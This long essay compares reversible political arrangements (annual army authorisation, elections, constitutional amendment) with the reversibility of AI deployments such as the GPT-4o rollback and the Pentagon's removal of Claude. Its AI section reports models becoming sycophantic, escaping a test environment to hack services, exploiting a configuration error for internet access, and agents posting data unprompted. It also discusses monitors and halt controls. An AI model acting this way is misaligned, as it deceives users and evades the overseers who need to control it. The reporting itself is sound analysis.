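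## Which reversible arrangements have lasted, and why?

The US Constitution still limits army funding to two years at a time, a rule Hamilton defended, so Congress has had to keep renewing the funding for more than two centuries. Britain has kept a similar requirement for a hundred years longer. Elections work in much the same way, since a lasting rule ends every government's term. These are probably the best counterexamples to the claim that reversible arrangements lose. In each case a permanent rule keeps something else temporary, but this doesn't explain why people maintain the rule.

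### Armies that need permission

In 1689, after James II lost the throne, Parliament declared that the Crown could not keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. The first Mutiny Act gave that consent for a few months and let the army punish mutiny and desertion. Parliament then renewed the Act nearly every year. Today it passes a full Act every five years and approves a short order in each year between. The current law, the Armed Forces Act 2006, was due to expire in 2026. According to the UK government, it contains nearly all the law on military discipline, and a new bill would extend it to the end of 2031. The bill had reached the House of Lords by July 2026 (UK Parliament, *Armed Forces Bill*, 2026).

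The Bill of Rights is legally an ordinary statute, so Parliament could drop the duty by a simple majority, which the government usually controls. But ministers defend the duty. In one debate, the armed forces minister, Luke Pollard, presented the yearly order as a constitutional requirement (Hansard, 2025). The defence secretary, John Healey, told MPs that granting this authority was among their most important formal responsibilities (Hansard, *All 7 contributions to the Armed Forces Bill 2024-26*).

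Ministers probably have practical reasons to keep the duty too. Time in Parliament is scarce, and renewal guarantees the Ministry of Defence a bill every five years. The government's page on the *Armed Forces Bill 2026* lists housing, reservists and military justice among the bill's other subjects. MPs get a regular chance to question ministers about the forces, and the yearly order takes little time because a small committee usually debates it. So the people who could abolish the duty gain from it, and nobody loses much.

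The duty to renew may also have lasted because it no longer changes anything. After England made peace with France in 1697, Parliament cut the army to about 7,000 men and let the Mutiny Act lapse until war approached again. But no recent Parliament has come close to refusing renewal, which would leave the forces without a working system of discipline. The army is permanent in practice, even though its legal basis is temporary.

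The American limit has stronger legal protection, since changing it would take two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. But government lawyers decided in 1904 and 1948 that it does not cover long contracts for weapons and equipment, so it applies to less of the military budget than the text suggests. The British duty has also become easier to meet, because the gap between full Acts has grown from about one year to five.

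### Why losers accept defeat

A party that loses an election could refuse to accept the result, and a losing government usually still commands the army on the day of the count. In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), the political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that losers comply because they expect another chance to win. If that chance is worth more to them than an attempt to seize power, they will accept defeat without anyone forcing them to. Such an arrangement is self-enforcing, meaning that people keep to it because it suits them, given what everyone else is doing.

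Suppose a term in office is worth 10 to a party and a term in opposition is worth 4. A losing party that tries to seize power has a 50% chance of holding it for good and a 50% chance of ending up with nothing, so it can expect 5 a term. If it accepts defeat, it gets 4 now, and with an even chance at each later election it can expect 7 a term after that. Over ten terms, accepting defeat is worth 67, compared with 50 for trying to seize power. But if the party has only a one in ten chance at each later election, it can expect 4.6 a term and is better off trying to seize power. In the long run, accepting defeat is the better choice only if the party's chance of winning each later election is above one in six.

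The rule lasts because the results don't. Losers who thought that a defeat was final would have much less reason to accept it.

An arrangement is also more likely to last if losing is not too bad. If opposition were worth 6 a term instead of 4, the party would accept defeat even if it never expected to win again. Przeworski later used similar reasoning to explain why democracy lasts longer in rich countries, where people already live well and so gain less from taking everything and have more to lose in the attempt.

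Przeworski, Michael Alvarez, José Antonio Cheibub and Fernando Limongi studied 135 countries over the period from 1950 to 1990. Democracies with an income below $1,000 a head, in 1985 prices, had an expected life of about eight years. This rose to 16 years for incomes between $1,000 and $2,000, 33 years between $2,000 and $4,000, and 100 years between $4,000 and $6,000. No democracy had fallen in a country with an income above $6,055 a head, Argentina's level when the army took power there in 1976. They concluded that wealth keeps democracies alive but does not bring them about.

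Carles Boix and Susan Stokes replied in 2003, using records from before 1950, that wealth both helps bring democracy about and helps it last. In 2008 Acemoglu and Robinson, with Simon Johnson and Pierre Yared, questioned both claims. Richer countries are more democratic, but after allowing for lasting differences between countries, the four researchers found that growth in a country's income does not make it more democratic. Something in a country's early history may have made it both rich and democratic.

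The definition of democracy is also a problem. Przeworski's team generally excluded countries whose ruling party had never lost an election, because nobody could tell whether it would leave office if it lost. Botswana was one of these countries, and its ruling party did leave when it lost in 2024, after 58 years in power. The exclusion is understandable, but it means that many of the democracies counted had already shown that losers would accept defeat.

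Elected governments can also weaken elections gradually. In 2020 V-Dem, a research project that rates political systems, stopped classing Hungary as a democracy, although its income per person was far above $6,055 and there had been no coup. The invented figures illustrate why the opposition might not revolt. If a government bends the rules until the opposition's chance of winning falls from 50% to 20%, the opposition can still expect 5.2 a term from taking part, more than it would get by fighting.

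### Constitutions that people can amend

Constitutions are a better test than armies or elections because researchers have counted those that ended as well as those that lasted. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers 792 constitutions of independent states from 1789 to 2006. Countries had replaced 518 of them and suspended 82, and 192 were still in force. About half ended by age 18, and only 19% reached age 50.

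If irreversible arrangements outlast reversible ones, constitutions that are hard to amend ought to last longer. To test this, the researchers needed to measure how hard each constitution was to amend. Wars and changes of government also lead to amendments, so the number of amendments isn't a good measure. The researchers estimated how much features of the amendment procedure, such as the size of the majority and the number of bodies that had to agree, affected the chance of an amendment in any year. They then predicted that chance for each constitution from its procedure alone, with everything else set to average.

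The second step was a survival model, which estimates the risk that a constitution will end at each age and can include those that have not ended yet. It controlled for wars, coups, ethnic divisions, wealth and other influences. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. If the risk of ending were the same every year, it would be about 0.7% a year for the easier one and 4% for the harder one.

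Elkins and colleagues explain this by arguing that leaders may replace a constitution that restricts them if they can't amend it. Getúlio Vargas could not stand for re-election in 1938 under Brazil's 1934 constitution, so in 1937 he declared it void. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela lacked the legislative support to amend their constitutions, and oversaw new ones that extended the president's term. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents of Argentina, Brazil and Colombia got their term limits relaxed by amendment, and the constitutions survived.

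The last group complicates the finding because those constitutions lasted by losing part of what made presidents easy to remove. A constitution's long life can therefore be a sign that its checks were easy to weaken.

The definition of an ending also accounts for some of the result. A constitution ended when a country suspended it or replaced it without following its amendment procedure. South Korea has completely overhauled its constitution several times by amendment, and it still counted as the same constitution. Where amendment is easy, more changes will count as amendments and fewer as endings. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because most amendments were small. Across 92 features, a constitution amended during a year had a correlation of 0.98 with its earlier text, while a new constitution had a correlation of only 0.53 with the one before it.

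Two of the same researchers, Ginsburg and Melton, contributed to a more serious objection. Their paper *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) found that a country's formal amendment procedure is a weaker predictor of how often it amends its constitution than its "amendment culture", measured by how often it had amended its previous constitution. *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016), a review of their work, adds that the various measures of how difficult a constitution is to amend agree poorly with each other. It also cites Britain, where a bare majority can change almost anything but politicians still hold back.

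If formal procedures matter so little, the figures of 70% and 13% are less reliable than the basic count, and a country can't expect to make its constitution last just by lowering a threshold. But the simple claim still looks doubtful, because it predicts that rigid constitutions last longer, and this evidence doesn't show that.

Norway's constitution dates from 1814 and is one of the two oldest still in force. In *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, a paper that Norway's foreign ministry funded for the bicentenary, Ginsburg and Melton (2014) count 316 amendments in 67 different years. An amendment has to be proposed in one parliament and approved by a two-thirds majority in a parliament elected later. Norwegians used this procedure to extend the vote, loosen the ties between church and state, and move from a constitutional monarchy towards parliamentary government.

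The US Constitution has lasted, but Lepore (2024), in *The Philosophy of Amendment*, calls it effectively impossible to amend since 1971. The only amendment ratified since then was proposed in 1789. The Constitution has survived partly because courts reinterpret it, which they can do without the votes an amendment requires. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions last longer where courts can reinterpret them.

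### Rules that survive a vote on themselves

A group can also work out in advance whether a voting rule would survive a vote to replace it. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson 2000, final version 2004) calls a voting rule self-stable if no other rule could defeat it in a vote held under its own terms. If a change needs *s* votes to pass, this means that, for every other threshold, fewer than *s* members prefer it to the present one.

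In one example, a group has ten members. Four are cautious, and each has a 1% chance of favouring any given change. The other six are keen, and each has a 99% chance. The members choose the voting threshold before they know what proposals will come up, and each wants to be on the winning side as often as possible.

The keen members want a threshold of four rather than the lowest possible one. If only three people favour a change, they are almost certainly three of the six keen members, so each keen member is slightly more likely to oppose it than favour it. If four favour it, each keen member has about a two in three chance of being among them. By the same reasoning, the cautious members want a threshold of eight.

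| Votes needed | Who wants to change the rule | Can they? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Everyone, to raise it | Yes |
| 4 | The 4 cautious members, to raise it | Yes |
| 5 or 6 | The 6 keen members, to lower it | Yes |
| 7 | The 6 keen members to lower it, the 4 cautious ones to raise it | No |
| 8 | The 6 keen members, to lower it | No |
| 9 or 10 | Everyone, to lower it | Yes |

Majority rule, which here means six votes, would not last. The keen members could lower the threshold to four, and the cautious members could then use four votes to raise it to eight, where it would stay. Keen members who foresaw this might leave majority rule alone, but the definition does not allow for foresight.

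The result changes if the group uses a different rule for changing its voting rule. Suppose six votes still pass an ordinary proposal, but changing the voting rule takes seven. The keen members are now one vote short, and majority rule survives, although nobody's preferences have changed. Barbera and Jackson prove that majority rule for ordinary decisions is always safe if changing it requires unanimity. A two-thirds requirement is not always enough. In a group of 16, for example, 11 keen members can lower the threshold by themselves.

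A threshold gives little protection if the rule for changing it is weaker. In California, school bonds needed approval from two thirds of voters, but a ballot measure could change that requirement with a simple majority. In 2000, a measure that cut it to 55% passed with 53.4% of the vote.

The model simplifies by assuming that members care equally about winning whichever side they are on and make up their minds independently. Barbera and Jackson suggest testing it on US Senate votes but don't do so. Still, the example shows why a group might protect its voting rule more strongly than its ordinary decisions, even if it wants those decisions to stay easy to reverse.

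### Jefferson's nineteen years

In September 1789, a few months after Madison persuaded Congress to put an end date in the Impost Act, Thomas Jefferson proposed a far more radical limit in a letter from Paris, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*. He argued that the earth belongs to the living and that no generation may bind the next. Using a French table of deaths, he calculated that half of all adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. Because the majority that had agreed to a public debt, law or constitution would no longer exist by then, he concluded that each should lapse after 19 years.

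Jefferson anticipated the objection that people could always repeal a law they disliked. He answered that being able to repeal a law is not the same as having it expire, because representation is unequal, factions capture assemblies, bribery corrupts them, and every proposal meets obstacles.

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in February 1790 that a government that had to be re-created at fixed dates would lose the respect that comes with age, stir up factions, and risk a gap with no government at all. He argued that debts could benefit people not yet born, for instance by paying for a war against an invader. If ordinary laws lapsed, most property rights would lapse with them, and property would lose value as the date approached. Jefferson had pointed to the obstacles to repealing a bad law, and Madison answered that it must then be just as hard to renew a good one in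 time.

Madison preferred to assume that people consent to existing laws unless they show otherwise. He thought that even majority rule depended on this assumption, because each new adult would otherwise have to agree to it individually. But he liked Jefferson's principle as a check on governments that burden their successors.

Jefferson was right that repealing a law is harder than not passing it. Otherwise, the results of close state referendums would not still have mattered decades later. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton report in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half of constitutions last more than nineteen years, about as long as Jefferson wanted. But they tend to end through coups, wars and changes of regime, while he hoped for orderly revision.

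Madison was right that expiring laws can leave gaps. The United States twice went without a central bank after a charter ran out, and Texas needed a special session to save its transport department. The army laws avoid such gaps because there are few of them and almost everyone wants them renewed. Under Jefferson's plan, a legislature that passed 150 new laws a year and renewed 80% of the old ones as they expired would, after several generations, face 750 expiring laws a year and renew 600 of them, so it could hardly give each one serious thought.

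Fourteen American states have compromised by requiring a vote every ten to twenty years on whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution. The vote is held whether or not any politician wants it, as Jefferson would have liked. Silence counts as consent, as Madison thought it should. If voters say no, the constitution stays in force, so there is no gap. New Yorkers said no in 2017 by more than four to one.

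### Protecting the right to revise

In the cases that have lasted, somebody powerful gains from the duty to renew or revise. MPs get a hold over ministers, ministers get a bill, and opposition parties get a route to office. Renewal is also routine enough that nobody has to organise a campaign for it. In most cases, the rule for changing an arrangement is harder to alter than the arrangement itself, because of a legal threshold in Norway and habit in Britain.

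These conditions come mostly from studying arrangements that lasted, so they may be less reliable than they seem. Brazil's 1934 constitution had a term limit and a strong judiciary, but it was only three years old when Vargas discarded it, and few people were ready to defend it. Defenders seem to matter more than legal protection, and they take time to gather. A Bolivian constitution of 1828 forbade any amendment until 1838, but Bolivia adopted a new one in 1831.

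A country could try to protect the right to revise with an unamendable clause guaranteeing that later majorities can always change ordinary laws and remove governments. Norway's constitution forbids amendments that contradict its principles, and Germany put certain provisions beyond amendment after the Second World War. But a clause protecting revision would itself be irreversible by the authority test, because nobody would have the legal power to abolish it. Jefferson could reasonably object that the dead were still binding the living.

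An entrenched right to revise would bind later voters, but less than an entrenched policy such as a tariff does, because it would stop them only from taking choices away from the voters after them. In the imaginary country that began with 1,000 reversible arrangements, a clause protecting that right would itself be permanent. But if it cut the yearly rate at which arrangements became permanent from 2% to 0.2%, the permanent share after fifty years would be about 9% instead of about 62%.

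The clause would have drawbacks. Somebody would have to decide whether a particular law threatens the right to revise, and this would usually be a court whose rulings no later majority could overturn by amendment. If the clause were so broad that a state could cancel any debt at will, the state would struggle to borrow for the war in Madison's example. It therefore seems better to protect the procedures for changing laws and removing governments than to make every decision reversible.

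A right to revise also has to be usable. *Amendment*, a comment on Lepore's work, argues that we can treat people as consenting to a constitution they never voted on because they have a real chance to change it lawfully. The US Constitution still has an amendment procedure, but if Lepore is right that nobody has been able to use it since 1971, Americans' silence is weak evidence that they consent.

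## Which AI deployments can still be undone?

A hosted AI model runs on its owner's computers. Customers send it messages and get answers back, but they never hold a copy, so the owner can change or withdraw it at any time. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did so in April 2025.

### Taking back an update

OpenAI changed the personality of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, every few months. The company finished releasing one such update on Friday 25 April, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

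By Sunday the staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and this removed much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

This version of ChatGPT was about as reversible as an AI deployment gets, because one company had the authority to roll it back, the earlier version was still available, and the rollback took a day. But the rollback could not change what people had already done on the model's advice. For example, someone who had quit a job because ChatGPT agreed with every complaint about the boss would not have gotten the job back.

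OpenAI took longer to notice the fault than to fix it. Its automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update first had liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. One of the changes had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model, and people tend to give good ratings to a model that agrees with them. So users' approval probably helped cause the fault and also helped hide it.

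This mistake met Collingridge's condition of being easy to discover, because anyone could see it in an ordinary conversation. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so a milder version might have stayed in place for months.

### Taking away a model that people like

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, and the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some people had become attached to the model, which had a reputation for trying to please. OpenAI (2026) said some subscribers had also needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model.

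OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on any given day. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could still use it until 3 April in Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. Software developers kept their access for the time being.

OpenAI took a day to withdraw the April update to GPT-4o and about eight months to withdraw the model itself from ChatGPT, although it had the same authority both times. Users had had the update for less than a week, and many disliked it, but they had had GPT-4o for over a year, and some had built work and habits around it. Investment and attachment, two explanations that Coate and Morris discuss, could both account for the difference.

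The 0.1% figure makes GPT-4o look easier to give up than it was. Only paying subscribers could choose it after August, so most of the other 99.9% had not decided against it. If 100 million people used ChatGPT on a given day, 0.1% would still be 100,000 people.

On the other hand, most model retirements seem to draw little protest. OpenAI removed GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and the original GPT-5, then about six months old, on the same day as GPT-4o, and it thought only GPT-4o needed a special explanation. A month later it retired GPT-5.1. ChatGPT's users change models several times a year, mostly because OpenAI makes the change, and they keep using ChatGPT.

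The supplier of a hosted model can withdraw or restore it, but users can do neither themselves. Subscribers who wanted GPT-4o back could complain, which worked once, but they had no copy of the model. The result of the authority test therefore depends on whether a person wants to withdraw a model or keep it.

### Pausing development

OpenAI has also paused work on unreleased models. In July 2026, some of its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced this in August, its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, which train models by reward, were still on hold while smaller ones continued.

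The second pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI gave these dates in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises. The public heard about the pause when it was about half over. On 26 September, Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

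A pause is easy to undo, because one company can end it on any day. The computers and the partly trained models are still there, and the main loss is time. Starting a pause has become easier too. OpenAI says it can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job. Output from its most capable research models also stops if the control system itself becomes unavailable, much as the British army's legal basis lapses by default.

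But a pause doesn't undo the events that led to it. During the summer, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had gathered public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. Stopping the agents doesn't remove those posts. OpenAI also has authority only over its own models. President Trump told reporters that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

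A company that pauses has to keep choosing to pause, while a release may need only one decision. OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and it could still decide to release the model later. How final a release is depends on its type. OpenAI can withdraw a hosted model, as it did with GPT-4o, but it can't withdraw a model it has published for anyone to download.

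### Removing Claude from the US government

The most ambitious attempt so far to undo an AI deployment began on 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the technology of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Existing deployments could continue for six months, according to the law firm Taft's analysis, *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using Claude for purposes including mass surveillance of Americans. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used against foreign technology firms. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that he also told the Pentagon to bar its contractors from doing business with Anthropic.

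The president needed only an afternoon to order the military to stop using Claude, but the difficulty of removing it was harder to judge. Claude had entered the Pentagon's classified networks in late 2024, and until shortly before the dispute it was the only large language model publicly known to be running there. The military used it for intelligence assessment, target analysis and operational modelling, and kept using it after the order because it was already part of certain classified systems. Malwarebytes' *Pentagon ditches Anthropic AI over security risk and OpenAI takes over* (2026) repeats a senior defence official's remark to Axios that it would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle".

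Removing Claude from the Pentagon's classified networks takes longer than swapping the model itself. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, the defence technology company that hosted Claude on those networks, said that taking out one model and installing another was simple. That step takes minutes, but staff also had to disconnect each system that used Claude, one at a time, and the replacement needed security approval before it could be used on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes "months and months and months".

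In March, Pentagon officials expected replacing Anthropic's AI services to take more than a month, according to heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*. The official deadline was in late August. Both figures are plans and don't show how long the work took. Still, the system had been in place for only a little over a year, and even opponents who were very angry and in a hurry set a six-month phase-out.

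Kahn also described a risk of switching models that doesn't appear in any contract. Each model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and people who had used Claude for months had learned where to look for Claude's. With a new model, they may keep checking for those and miss the new ones. The risk is greatest for the people who had learned Claude best and built the most customised ways of working with it.

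Other AI models replaced Claude. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks almost at once, and its models arrived through Amazon's cloud service. Digital Watch's *Anthropic dispute pushes Pentagon toward new AI providers* reports that the Pentagon also approved models from Elon Musk's company xAI for classified work, and that Google's Gemini went first to its unclassified networks. The disputed conditions partly returned too. *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk* reports that OpenAI amended its agreement on 2 March, ostensibly to limit its use for surveillance and autonomous weapons. It is unclear how strictly the new limits bind the military, but the government seems to have found it easier to change its supplier than to escape the argument over limits.

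Some contractors expected far less trouble. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the weapons maker Lockheed Martin said it would follow the order and predicted "minimal impacts", because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models for any part of its work. The explanation is plausible, though Lockheed had every reason to sound untroubled. It suggests that the Pentagon's difficulty came less from AI in general than from having had only one model on its classified networks.

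### How dependence grows

A customer can become dependent on a supplier without signing a long contract. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) lists what an essential service may have to do before it can leave a cloud provider. It may need to rewrite its applications for another company's interface, move large amounts of data, replace the services that check users' identities and monitor the system, and retrain its staff. If it has fine-tuned a model (trained it further on its own examples), it has to do that again. The purchases that created this work were each sensible at the time, and none looked like a commitment to the provider.

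Tran says a government can therefore keep full legal authority over a service but have no practical way to change its provider. Of the four tests, such a service passes the one for authority and fails those for cost and time. Tran uses "retained option value" for whether an alternative remains technically, contractually and organisationally feasible. Most countries have no published assessment of this. Tran reviewed indicators from the OECD, the IMF and the World Bank and found that they largely don't measure whether exit is feasible.

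By Kahn's account, the Pentagon's use of Claude was easy to undo in one respect, because it used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent. Claude sat on top of existing software and summarised information, and it could not launch a weapon. An analyst who loses a tool that summarises reports still knows what the reports are for. But if an agent runs a whole process, such as handling insurance claims from the first letter to the payment, there could be nobody left who knows all the steps.

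An organization loses that knowledge gradually and needs time to rebuild it. Suppose an office has 100 people who can handle claims by hand. It gives the work to an agent and stops hiring, and 20% of the trained people leave each year. If the office later wants to go back, each trained person can train two others every six months, and those can then train others. After five years, 33 trained people are left, and getting back to 100 takes about six months. After ten years, 11 are left, and it takes about a year. After twenty years, one is left, and it takes more than two years.

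In this example, going back gets slowly harder, then suddenly much harder when the last trained person leaves, because nobody can teach newcomers. A manager who checked every year would see nothing alarming for two decades. The real rate of loss may be much faster or slower. A company could also hire people from competitors that still did the work by hand, but there would be nobody to hire if the whole industry had changed over at about the same time.

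In any of those years, that office might take a few weeks to switch from one agent to another. Having many suppliers makes it easier to drop a particular model, but it may also make it harder to stop relying on AI, because a dissatisfied customer moves to a rival instead of returning to the old way of working. Adapters had a similar effect on railways, where they made mismatched gauges easier to work with and so reduced the pressure to replace them.

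### Relying on AI without checking it

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's model of competing technologies to describe how a whole group could become dependent on AI. People choose between delegating their work to AI with little checking and verifying what it produces. Hila keeps Arthur's increasing returns but adds that the quality of delegated work falls as more people delegate, because errors get through and people lose the ability to recognise them.

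Hila's formula for what a person gets from delegating is the quality of the result divided by the effort it takes, plus a gain for each person who works the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a profession has 100 members. Checked work always has a quality of 10 and takes an effort of 4. Delegated work takes an effort of 2, and its quality starts at 10 and falls steadily as more people delegate. Each person also gains 0.01 for every member who works as they do, including themselves.

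If everyone checks, each gets 10 / 4 + 1 = 3.5. The first person to delegate gets almost 5, so others follow. If quality has fallen to 4 by the time everyone delegates, each gets 4 / 2 + 1 = 3, less than the 3.5 they started with. But if one member goes back to checking while the others still delegate, that member gets only 10 / 4 + 0.01 = 2.51, so nobody does. Hila calls this delegation lock-in. It is a prisoner's dilemma, where each person does better by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off when they all make it.

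The result depends heavily on how far quality falls.

| Quality if all 100 delegated | How many delegate | What each person gets |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Everyone | 5 |
| 4 | Everyone | 3 |
| 0 | About half | About 3 |

When quality holds up well, everyone gains by delegating. When quality would collapse, enough people keep checking to stop the decline halfway. Hila describes a similar mixed outcome, in which a persistent minority of careful users keeps the rest from delegating everything. With these numbers, everyone delegates and regrets it only if the final quality lies between about 3 and 5.

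That range is narrow if people can see the quality falling, but Hila expects many errors to go unnoticed. If nobody noticed any, everyone would delegate in all three cases, and in the last one each person would end up with 1.

Lost skill can then make the situation permanent. Suppose that after some years of delegating, checking takes an effort of 8 instead of 4. Even if all 100 members agreed to go back together, each would get 10 / 8 + 1 = 2.25, which is less than the 3 they get by staying. They would have been better off if they had never started delegating.

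Hila's model is theoretical and includes no estimates of how much quality or skill people lose. The equation and the written argument also don't quite match, because quality falls from the first user in the equation, while the text allows it to rise at first and fall only after some threshold. The model also leaves out improvements in AI, which have been fast and could keep quality rising even as more people delegate. It is most useful for identifying what to measure, starting with whether people who have delegated a task for a year can still find the errors in it.

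Others doubt that reliance will simply keep growing. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios of "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence as AI systems take over more of the work of running society. Jedlička says these scenarios include only feedback that reinforces the trend, and leave out people who organise against it, governments that quarrel with companies, and users who become attached to one system and resist another. Because of these forces, AI's spread might branch or reverse.

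The events of 2025 and 2026 support part of this. A quarrel ended a major deployment of Claude, and users' attachment to GPT-4o brought it back. But the users who protested wanted to keep an AI model, and the government replaced one company's models with its rivals' models, so neither conflict led anyone to rely on AI less.

### When nobody can recall the model

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Such a model fails the authority test in the same way as a file on a public website. Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said of the GPT-4o rollback that OpenAI could not have done the same with an open model. This is mostly right, although the developer could have published a corrected version, and many users would probably have installed it. It could not have made the others do so, and the protest of August 2025 suggests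 that some people would have preferred the version that flattered them.

If GPT-4o had been open-weight, those users could have kept running it whatever OpenAI decided. Open weights might appeal to a government for the same reason. A senior Pentagon official told CBS News that the military would not let a supplier insert itself into the chain of command by restricting how it used a critical tool. The supplier of an open-weight model can write conditions into its licence, but it cannot switch the model off. OpenAI argues that open models are useful where security, national control or rules about where data may be stored favour running a model locally.

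The people who gain from an irreversible release are often those who use it, while everyone bears the risk of a harmful model that nobody can withdraw. A developer that is unsure about a model can at least host it first and publish the weights later, since it cannot take them back once they are published.

Using an open-weight model is different from releasing one, because a company can stop using it. In November 2026 the chairs of two US House committees warned in a report that removing Chinese open-weight models from American firms would take years. That is much longer than the six months the Pentagon got, but some difference is to be expected. The Pentagon had one supplier to remove and a single chain of command, whereas there are many firms and nobody has a full list of where they use these models. Many firms have probably also adapted their copies to their own products. But the warning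 is a forecast, and Lockheed Martin's statement suggests that a firm with several suppliers may switch much faster. Even if every American firm removed the models, everyone else could still use them.

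## What would keep a reversible AI deployment regime in place?

A deployment regime is the set of rules and practices that determine which AI systems people use, where and for how long they use them, and who can withdraw them. Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what to change. This applies to a deployment regime too, because companies, agencies and users arrange their work around the rules they start with.

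Watney's *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* gives an example from AI safety. Two or three years ago, most researchers thought developers should include alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) in training data, so that models would understand what people wanted. The emerging view is that developers should leave it out, because the same text can teach models to evade the safeguards it describes. A law that required the earlier practice would now force developers to do something that many researchers think is harmful.

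Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve this problem. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* describes how he thought people could keep the cost of correcting mistakes low. They can spread a task over many small units instead of a few large ones, and use several technologies so that nobody depends on one. If nobody knows what a correction will cost, they can prefer options with low fixed costs, which lose less money if abandoned. Collingridge treated long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure as warning signs, and found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing and the US space shuttle.

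The data centres behind a leading AI model have all of these traits, while an office that rents one of several available hosted models has almost none. So using AI is probably easier to keep reversible than building it.

Collingridge said less about who would keep choosing the correctable option. He thought learning by trial and error requires several interest groups to share power, each with a veto. But Genus and Stirling point out that he did not explain how to decide which groups count as affected, or how the weaker ones would gain influence. More recent proposals try to fill this gap with institutions.

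### Proposals for keeping AI decisions open

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that every major new law or institution carry a reauthorisation clause, so that it ends unless people approve it again. He proposes this because AGI could let people make commitments that bind indefinitely. He thinks the clauses are most useful for questions that nobody is yet wise enough to decide well, such as what rights to give AI systems and how to use resources in space.

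A law could expire after a number of years, such as 20, or after a certain amount of computation. The second option allows for the possibility that AI will bring about many decades of change in a few years. Suppose a law ends after the world has done 1,000 units of computation, and the world now does 10 units a year. At a constant rate the law would last a century, but if computation doubled every year it would last less than seven years. A second term of 1,000 units would then last about one year, and a third about seven months. Legislators would have to renew the law more and more often unless each term allowed more computation than the last. Somebody would also have to measure the computation, and data centre owners might have reasons to misreport it.

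MacAskill also wants to apply the idea to AGI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he presents as work in progress, includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". The project would begin under interim terms, as the satellite organisation Intelsat did, and members would have to agree definitive ones within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project, which would contract one or more companies to build AGI.

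The timing is the weak point. When the interim terms of the real Intelsat ended, the United States had already settled the choice of satellites, but it still needed other countries' ground stations. Five years after AGI, the country with most control over it might not need the others. MacAskill recognises this danger and thinks that whoever controls superintelligence might come to control the world. He proposes physical safeguards. Half the computing capacity would be outside the United States, the leaders of every founding member could shut down the data centres, and the model's weights would be encrypted and split among the founders if this proved technically possible. No one knows whether these safeguards would hold against a member with a superintelligent adviser.

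Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to hold off on most regulation while preparing to regulate well. They argue that governments predict technology badly and that rules are hard to change once adopted. For example, Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer soon made most of the Act obsolete. But they also expect AI to become powerful enough to need some regulation, and they think that recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and designing legal powers takes years. They therefore want governments to start building this capacity now, with reporting rules, protection for whistleblowers, testing of models before release, and legal definitions that regulators can update quickly. The proposal is "radical" because they think governments should spend almost any amount on this, even if there is a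 95% chance that a given measure achieves nothing.

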